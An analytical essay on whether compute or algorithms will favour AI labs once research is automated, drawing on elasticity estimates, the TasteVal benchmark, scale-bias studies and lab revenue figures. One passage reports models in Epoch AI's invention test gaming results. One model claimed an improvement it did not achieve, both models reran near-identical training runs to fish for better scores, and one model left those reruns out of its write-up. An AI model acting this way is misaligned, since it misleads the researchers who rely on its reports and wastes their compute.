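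The fixed ratio is a much bigger problem for the second model, which is meant to show how labs trade researchers against experiments. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. The estimate then depends only on whether labs with similar training compute employed fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu accept that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

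The first model ignores improvements in algorithms. If better methods let a lab learn more from each chip-hour, the effective price of research compute fell even faster than its rental price. Correcting for steady progress of this kind would lower the estimate of 2.58 towards 1, but not below it.

Both models also assume that labs can hire as many people as they like at the going wage, which a lab trying to double its staff in a year can't do. They assume that labs rent chips at the listed price, although a very large customer can usually negotiate a discount. Both also treat all researchers as equally good, so neither can be used to predict what would happen if researchers became cleverer or faster.

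Whitfill and Wu found the same disagreement between the two models in every variation they tried, and they don't choose between them. They point out that adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the answer if the first model were right. It changed the answer completely, which favours the second model and the compute view. But the second model has worse data, so the evidence in its favour is weak.

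Labs could improve these estimates without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI researchers, and how fast their algorithms are improving.

### Taste as a substitute for chips

Another approach is to measure how much compute a researcher saves by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for 20 AI models on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a discarded one as an example. In it, the researcher must pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, with the aim of making a small model as good as possible at predicting new text in all nine.

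The model under test reads the results so far and describes the next experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budgets, after being paid to read up on the field. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

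The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Two attempts seldom finish with equally good results, so the comparison measures how quickly the stronger attempt reached the weaker one's final result. Jaffe and Sherburn then averaged over six attempts at each task and over all the tasks.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
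|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

The last two models refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone made little difference. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

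The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. At the recent rate, a lab whose automated researchers were five months ahead of a rival's would have roughly a threefold advantage in taste. That could cancel the chip lab's threefold hardware advantage, which is good evidence for the algorithm view.

The equivalence isn't exact, though. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on one chip, one experiment at a time. A lab with more chips can run many experiments at once, but it can't learn from one before designing the others. Recent models have mostly become faster at reaching a good result. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling about every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration.

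Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments. Models often wait idly while an experiment runs. In a modified version, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results in advance, set conditions for stopping an experiment early, and read more of the literature. Davidson expected superintelligent researchers to save compute in much the same ways. With the change, Opus 5.0 was about 1.38 times as efficient with compute and cost 53% more to run. But the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

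A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and had them predict the scores. Random variation in training limits how accurate any prediction can be. The simplest guess is that the next score will be the same as the last, and the best models were about halfway from that guess's accuracy to the limit. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will cover 90% of that distance by late 2030, which is slow compared with the growth in the multiplier.

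These tasks also come with a quick and reliable way to score each attempt, whereas a lab testing a new idea often has to work out for itself what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with had still known the scoring method.

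Someone who holds the compute view could accept all of these results. Every experiment ran on a single chip, so the results show that taste saves compute where small experiments are informative, but not whether it would do so for a method that works only at large scale.

Even so, taste could strengthen the software loop a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model, where it makes experimental compute about 16% more productive for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to human staff, the loop would sustain itself under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to humans, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations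 because they assume that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on one chip.

### Inventing a method

Researchers need new ideas to test as well as good experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that automated researchers submitted. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined several known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the lack of novelty may be due as much to the 40-hour problems as to the AI.

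*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a harder test by Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper introducing that method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and cut off their internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as many as in TasteVal, and had to do everything from finding the idea to analysing the results.

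Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong existing baseline, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

Both models also wasted experiments. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. In a lab that is short of chips, such reruns would waste scarce compute as well as the time of the human researchers who have to check the results.

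Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, but neither matched its result. Astra got the best score with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several experiments failed. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

This is a serious problem for the algorithm view, at least for now. If automated researchers mainly improve on known methods, every lab that knows those methods can make the same improvements, and the lab with the most chips can make them fastest. However, the test covers only one invention, and a published success is a demanding standard that most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match too.

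Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result when it tested newer models without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none of them found a fundamentally new method.

### OpenAI's spending on coding agents

A lab can use the same chips for experiments or for automated researchers, so how it divides them is another clue. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, for example, it reached 10%.

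OpenAI was therefore willing to give up some experiments, or at least chips that could have run them, to get more AI labour. AI labour became cheaper for its quality, and OpenAI devoted a larger share of its compute to it. Under Whitfill and Wu's first model, this could be a sign that AI labour and experiments are substitutes.

But the agents may have been replacing human work rather than experiments. A researcher who hands coding to an agent uses more inference compute but still needs as many experiments. To tell which happened, we would need to know how OpenAI's total spending on labour, including salaries, changed relative to its spending on experiments. The company hasn't published that.

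The increase is also weak evidence of how much research the agents achieved, and OpenAI warns that such figures do not measure research progress on their own. Most of the agents' work was still fairly routine. In OpenAI's breakdown of what researchers used them for up to August 2026, high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. More labour of this kind helps a lab run more experiments, but it probably does little to reduce the number the lab needs.

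### An experiment that would settle it

A randomised experiment could measure the elasticity without relying on what labs chose to buy. Organisers would give many teams of automated researchers the same problem and randomly assign each team an amount of labour and a number of chips. They would then compare how much each team improved the algorithm.

The range of labour would have to be very wide. The table uses the substitution function with equal weights on labour and compute. It shows how much research a team would do compared with one that had the same chips and the baseline amount of labour.

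| Elasticity, *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2.0 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

With ten times the labour, the results for elasticities of 0.5 and 0.7 are close enough that random variation could easily hide the difference. With 100 times the labour, a low ceiling would be fairly easy to detect. Varying the chips as well would show whether the same elasticity explains both kinds of change, and would provide the weights that the table assumes.

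In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn already did half of this experiment by varying how much one model thought while keeping the compute budget at 40 hours. Varying the budget too would be cheap by a lab's standards, although the teams with 100 times the labour would cost far more than $282 an attempt.

But small experiments alone couldn't decide between Whitfill and Wu's two models. Some teams would also need to run experiments near frontier size, and the organisers would have to test every team's best method in a large training run. Labour could make up for a shortage of chips if the teams that had only small experiments found methods that worked just as well at full scale, but not if their methods failed there. If 100 teams each ran one experiment 1% as large as GPT-4.5's training run, the trial would cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion at the prices Epoch AI used, so only a company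 with plenty of chips could carry it out.

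## Do better algorithms help most those with the most compute?

A method that works at every scale can still help some labs more than others. Suppose it cuts the compute needed for a small training run by a tenth and for a very large run by three quarters. Even if every lab learned it on the same day, the lab with the largest run would gain the most. Progress is scale-biased when it saves a larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones. If automated researchers mostly find scale-biased methods, their discoveries will favour whoever has the most chips, regardless of which lab makes the discoveries.

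### Which inventions made training cheaper

A widely cited estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

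| Part of the model or its training | Newer version | Older version | Compute saved by the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the model's internal numbers in a steady range | before each step | after each step | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 times |
| Encoding of word order | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44 times |
| Activation function | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 times |
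| Schedule for the size of adjustments | cosine | older schedules | under 1.05 times |

These gains are small, and they overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T and so exaggerate how much engines have improved. Published estimates for three improvements they didn't test, including better training data, bring the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

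Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with 1.6 million parameters up to between 20 and 30 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times to reach better accuracy. But a Transformer with older components improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one. So the switch from LSTMs to Transformers helps large labs more, while the smaller refinements help labs of every size about equally.

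They used published formulas to calculate a second gain that grows with scale, which comes from replacing an influential 2020 rule for allocating extra compute with a 2022 rule known as Chinchilla. The 2020 rule puts most of the extra compute into larger models, while Chinchilla divides it evenly between larger models and more training text. Following the older rule becomes more wasteful as training runs get very large.

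Extending these curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change of design contributes a factor of 352, the new rule a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. At 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only 20-fold. Under Moore's law, chips would have become about 32 times better in ten years, so a developer working at that scale may have gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

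The 3,360 figure is extrapolated a very long way from experiments that used roughly a hundred-thousandth of that compute. If the measured difference in how the two designs scale is wrong by a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the two scale-biased changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. Few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between the designs. The original 22,000 may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for bias could cut it about tenfold, which would leave nothing unexplained.

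### What scale bias does to the two labs

The chip lab has three times the algorithm lab's compute. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that the chip lab's avoidable prediction error would be about 7% lower than the algorithm lab's if both trained LSTMs, and nearly 10% lower if both trained Transformers. The discovery of the Transformer, even if both labs shared it, would therefore have increased the chip lab's advantage by over a third.

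The algorithm lab's own methods might also be scale-biased. If they were as scale-biased as the Transformer, methods that tripled efficiency at the chip lab's scale would only about double it at the algorithm lab's. The algorithm lab would then have about twice the effective compute it had with the old methods. The chip lab would have three times that original amount without any new methods, and nine times if the new methods leaked.

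Scale bias also makes good methods harder for a small lab to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important invention may look unimpressive in small tests, or even make a small model worse. Automated researchers that can run only small experiments might then reject it.

### More algorithms than the chips can use

In their main model, Cunningham and colleagues multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute, so a better algorithm helps every lab by the same factor. In an appendix, they consider an extreme case of scale bias:

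*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *C* is capability, *A* is the level of the lab's algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. Better algorithms raise capability in proportion until *A* reaches *T*. After that, they don't raise it further until the lab gets more compute.

Suppose one lab has 10 units of compute, another has 30, and both always know the same algorithms. Automated research then raises *A* from 5 to 1,000.

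| | Lab with 10 units | Lab with 30 units | Larger lab's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leap | 50 | 150 | 3 times |
| After the leap | 100 | 900 | 9 times |
| After the leap, if *C* = *A* × *T* | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 times |

A 200-fold improvement in algorithms only doubles the smaller lab's capability but multiplies the larger lab's by six. After that, neither lab can improve further without more compute. If the smaller lab then triples its compute, its capability rises ninefold, because the better algorithms needed more chips to have their full effect. In such a world, the software loop would soon stall, and the labs that could buy chips fastest would pull ahead.

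Scale bias is much milder in reality than in the model. In the model, when algorithms are plentiful, ten times the compute makes them ten times as valuable. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves on which ten times the compute makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM only about 2.4 times as large.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the bias. Labs may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were building larger runs. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they had, and couldn't have tested them anyway. A lab with a fixed supply of chips would have different incentives, and might direct its automated researchers to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement could then continue without new chips.

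There is some support for this. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. Because the target stayed the same, researchers made those gains with less and less compute. At the 1.5-fold yearly rate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach's work for small models, the compute needed would have fallen only about 17-fold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-2 was much larger than any model in Gundlach's experiments and because those experiments left out improvements in data.

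A lab with few chips may gain most from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that data quality matters less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. If so, better data helps small labs more than large ones. Automated researchers could also test many choices of data.

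But Patel and Han think work on the models themselves did more to let labs use more compute than to improve efficiency. Much of it stopped large runs from breaking down or running out of memory. That kind of progress does little for a lab that has no more compute to use.

### How much this weakens the software loop

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale bias weakens the loop but expects the effect to be small. If some past efficiency gains appeared only because training runs grew, estimates of the return to research are too high for a lab whose compute has stopped growing.

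Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the lab should test the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations. If matching that result with the 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the new methods are actually 2.5 times as efficient at fixed compute. The return to research is calculated from the logarithm of the efficiency gain, so the correction lowers it by about a quarter.

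Reducing the return to research by a quarter is a small correction only if the loop was well above its threshold. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at about 1. Lowering it to 0.75 would raise the gain in research productivity needed for each extra point of capability from 15% to about 20%.

Davidson's correction is also small because it compares models trained a year apart, with only a threefold difference in compute. Compute can differ much more between labs. A bias that hardly slows the leader's own loop could still leave a lab with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute far behind, even if that lab copied every method.

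### The acceleration of 2026

If scale bias is strong, a lab could appear to make little progress for years and then improve very quickly when it trained a larger model. OpenAI's recent record looks rather like this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of where the company stood.

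OpenAI measured how well 13 models, before any reinforcement learning, predicted a fixed sample of its own code that was kept out of their training data. The measure was loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better predictions.

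*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

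The change looks more dramatic because the earlier period was unusually slow. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered loss by 0.08, which would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pre-training then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a simple explanation that doesn't require automation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, and it had spare compute for larger runs. In support, gw cites OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition.

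A rough calculation makes this more plausible. Over a short range, each doubling of effective compute lowers loss by about the same amount, so for loss to fall seven times as fast, effective compute must double seven times as often. If OpenAI's effective compute for pre-training had been tripling every year before the break, it would have had to grow about 2,000-fold a year afterwards. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, 17-fold annual growth would have been enough. A backlog of methods and a much larger run could together produce 17-fold growth, but 2,000-fold growth is hard to believe.

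The measurement has problems too. Mowshowitz notes that the code sample was small and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens, which could affect the scores, but it made that change with GPT-4o, well before the break.

Lower loss doesn't translate directly into capability, either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about what loss leaves out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open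 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, so it can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Even that wouldn't show how much AI had contributed to the algorithms unless OpenAI also disclosed which improvements its automated researchers found. To measure scale bias, OpenAI could run Davidson's test and train small models with its newest methods.

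The speed-up at Anthropic similarly doesn't show whether progress would have continued if training runs had stopped growing, though METR's statement that it saw "no foreseeable bottlenecks" is some evidence that it would. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of the pace does rule out the strictest limits on what labour can achieve without more compute.

If gw is right, OpenAI had useful methods for up to two years before it trained a model large enough to benefit fully from them. A lab with the same methods but no spare chips would have had to wait longer. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly from research done by AI. If those algorithms favor large-scale training as much as the Transformer did, a lab with more chips would gain more from them than a lab with better algorithms, even if the second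 lab discovered them.

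## How much compute revenue and borrowing can buy

If new algorithms give the biggest advantage to the lab with the most chips, a lab's prospects depend partly on how quickly it can add chips. In the revenue loop, a lab sells better models and spends the income on compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have both expanded very fast, but only Anthropic's revenue comes close to covering its costs.

### What the two labs earn and spend

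Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI's sales nearly tripled over the same period, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports.

| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
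| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Revenue plus loss, or total operating costs | $17.5 billion | about $20.9 billion |
| Share of costs covered by revenue | 97% | 48% |

The comparison probably flatters OpenAI. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss as an adjusted figure, and companies usually leave costs such as pay in shares out of such figures. Anthropic's loss includes the $2.0 billion of donation charges, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

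*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's finances have improved greatly since late 2025, when it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. But its compute bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to almost $10 billion in the third, growing much faster than its revenue. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also describes this change. Revenue had grown by 144% in the second quarter, three times as fast as in the third.

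OpenAI's losses are still growing, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion in a quarter, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). In August, Patel thought the company might start making a profit in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Epoch AI has the best data on what this spending bought. It converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into H100-equivalents, using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably rented.

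| End of year | OpenAI's power | OpenAI's computing capacity | Anthropic's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 H100-equivalents | |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 | |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million | 1.4 gigawatts |
| 2026 (Patel's forecast) | over 5 gigawatts | | over 5 gigawatts |

OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, a little slower than before. The Anthropic figure for 2025 comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor.

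OpenAI grew this much while losing money, so a lab's ability to raise money from investors has so far mattered at least as much as its revenue. This fits poorly with the revenue view, which predicts that the lab with stronger sales will pull ahead in compute. Anthropic is catching up, but it has also been raising enormous sums, so its progress may not be due to sales alone.

### When the loops together sustain an acceleration

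Together, the software loop and the revenue loop can sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. The general result comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI.

Take a simple case with only two things that accumulate, algorithms and compute. The numbers are invented.

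| | Effect on the pace of algorithmic improvement | Effect on the pace of adding compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better algorithms | 0.6% faster | 0.5% faster |
| 1% more compute | 0.5% faster | 0.5% faster |

If compute is fixed, making algorithms 1% better speeds up their improvement by only 0.6%, so their percentage growth slows. Percentage growth in compute also slows if algorithms are fixed. But if both increase by 1%, algorithms improve 1.1% faster and the lab adds compute 1.0% faster. These rates now keep up with the levels of algorithms and compute, so growth accelerates.

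With more inputs, these effects form a larger table, or matrix. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues show that the acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the loops multiply a boost once the boost's parts have settled into fixed proportions. In the example it is about 1.05.

For an AI lab, Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition into a sum of three terms. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

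*ac*/(1 − *s*) + *y*(*t* + *d*) + *ay*(*e* + *k*)/(1 − *s*) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

| Symbol | A 1% rise in | changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | algorithmic efficiency | capability | assumed equal to *t* |
| *t* | training compute | capability | fairly good, from past models |
| *d* | data | capability | hardly any |
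| *y* | capability | revenue | little direct evidence |
| *c* | capability | pace of algorithmic improvement | almost none |
| *e* | experimental compute | pace of algorithmic improvement | indirect, from spending |
| *k* | inference compute for research | pace of algorithmic improvement | none |
| *s* | algorithmic efficiency | pace of further improvement | only as part of the return to research |

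The first term is the software loop. In the second, a better model brings in money for training compute and data, which improve the next model directly. In the third, the money pays for experiments and automated researchers, which improve the algorithms. If better models brought in no extra money, *y* would be zero and only the software loop would remain.

The research budgets that Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish would make *e* and *k* much easier to estimate. If a lab gets as much research effort as it can for its money, the share of its budget spent on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. *y* would be much harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years, whereas Anthropic's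 revenue grew twelvefold in one year. So *y* could be large for a lab but tiny for the whole economy.

Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the combined condition, but their figures for the software loop allow a rough estimate. Multiplying a return to research of 1, a 9% gain in research effort per ECI point and 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute gives about 0.6. The revenue terms then have to supply the other 0.4 for the total to reach 1. If compute takes two-thirds of the research budget and we ignore data, the condition holds when each doubling of training compute leads to a model that earns about 19% more. Without algorithmic progress, revenue would have to double with each doubling of compute.

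A 19% gain sounds small beside Anthropic's revenue, which has grown far faster than its compute. But most of that revenue growth could have come from sources other than larger training runs. Better algorithms, new products, extra chips to serve customers, and customers who left other labs all contributed. If every lab trained a model twice as large, none of them could gain by taking customers from the others. The 0.6 is also generous, because it relies on engineers' own reports of a fourfold gain and on methods that help runs of every size equally.

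Nor does the condition say how quickly anything happens. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the software loop partly because the revenue loop is slower.

The required gain in revenue would be larger if a lab's own orders pushed up the price of chips. If doubling its spending bought only 50% more chips, the required gain would be about 34% instead of 19%.

### The labs' share of the world's chips

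Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the labs at Google and Meta, the share was probably under half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models and AI for other fields such as biology.

The two leaders could therefore grow faster than the world's supply by taking chips that others would have used. OpenAI's capacity was growing about fourfold a year, and the world's threefold. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI assumes that both leaders grow at OpenAI's rate, starting from a combined 20% of world capacity. Their share then rises by a third each year and passes 80% within five years.

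Patel's forecast starts from power instead of chips. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028.

| End of year | Two labs' share of world compute in Epoch AI's illustration | Their share of the power added that year, from Patel | Their combined power at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | | about 3 gigawatts |
| 2026 | 27% | about 30% | 10–12 gigawatts |
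| 2027 | 36% | 40–50% | 30–37 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 47% | 70–80% | 79–93 gigawatts |

The two approaches give similar answers. Patel puts the world total at over 200 gigawatts by the end of 2028, so the labs would have a little under half of the power. They would have a larger share of the computing capacity because more of their chips would be new, and he says recent chips do three to five times as much computation per watt as the previous generation.

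Patel calls a combined 100 gigawatts a very aggressive goal, and his central figures fall short of it. To reach it, the labs would need half of all the capacity added in 2027 and then 80% of 80 gigawatts in 2028, which he treats as an upper limit.

Renting 100 gigawatts at $12.5 million a megawatt would cost the two labs $1.25 trillion a year. Their combined revenue is running at about $108 billion a year, so it would have to triple every year until the end of 2028 just to cover the rent. If their bidding pushed the average price to $40 million a megawatt, revenue would have to grow fivefold a year. It grew almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, which is nearly that fast, but that pace would have to continue for nine more quarters, and Anthropic's growth has already slowed sharply.

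### Why growth has to slow

The two labs' compute can grow faster than the world's supply only while they can take a larger share of it from other users. In Epoch AI's illustration, a sixth year of this growth would take the two labs past 100% of the world's compute, so before then their growth has to slow to the rate at which the industry adds compute. That will happen sooner if Google, Meta and xAI also expand.

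By Patel's figures, the change could be abrupt. He expects the world to add 90 to 100 gigawatts in 2029. If the two labs started that year with 100 gigawatts and took every new chip in the world, their power would roughly double. If they took half, it would grow by about 50%. Both are well below the tripling that OpenAI managed in 2024 and 2025. Better chips would make computing capacity grow faster than power, but they already do that.

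The industry could speed up instead, but not for long. Epoch AI calculates that once the labs use most of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require capital expenditure to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. Annual spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030. Dwarkesh Patel gave a similar figure in the interview, close to $10 trillion a year by the end of 2030, or nearly a tenth of the world economy. Spending on that scale is plausible only if AI is already making the economy grow much faster.

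Factories respond slowly too. The machines that make advanced chips depend on mirrors from Carl Zeiss, a German optics company. Patel says Zeiss has only recently accepted that it needs to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. He thinks giving Zeiss $10 billion to expand would help, but every other company in the supply chain would need money too. He doesn't expect this to happen before 2029, because capital is scarce.

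Progress would continue even if growth slowed, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years with flat spending and researchers could still improve algorithms. But the revenue loop would change once the leading labs had no other users of compute left to displace. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI can both expand quickly. Afterwards, a lab could grow faster than the industry only by outbidding the other leading labs, and more of any extra revenue would go into raising compute prices. Better algorithms would then matter more for getting ahead.

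### Money from investors and lenders

The labs may run short of money before they run short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the labs' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. They suggest that *y* could measure how much a better model adds to a lab's whole budget, including money from investors. The loop then runs faster, because investors can pay for compute years before customers do, but it can also reverse as soon as investors change their minds.

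Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. A single fundraising round in May brought in $65 billion, over 16 times as much, and left the company with $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully.

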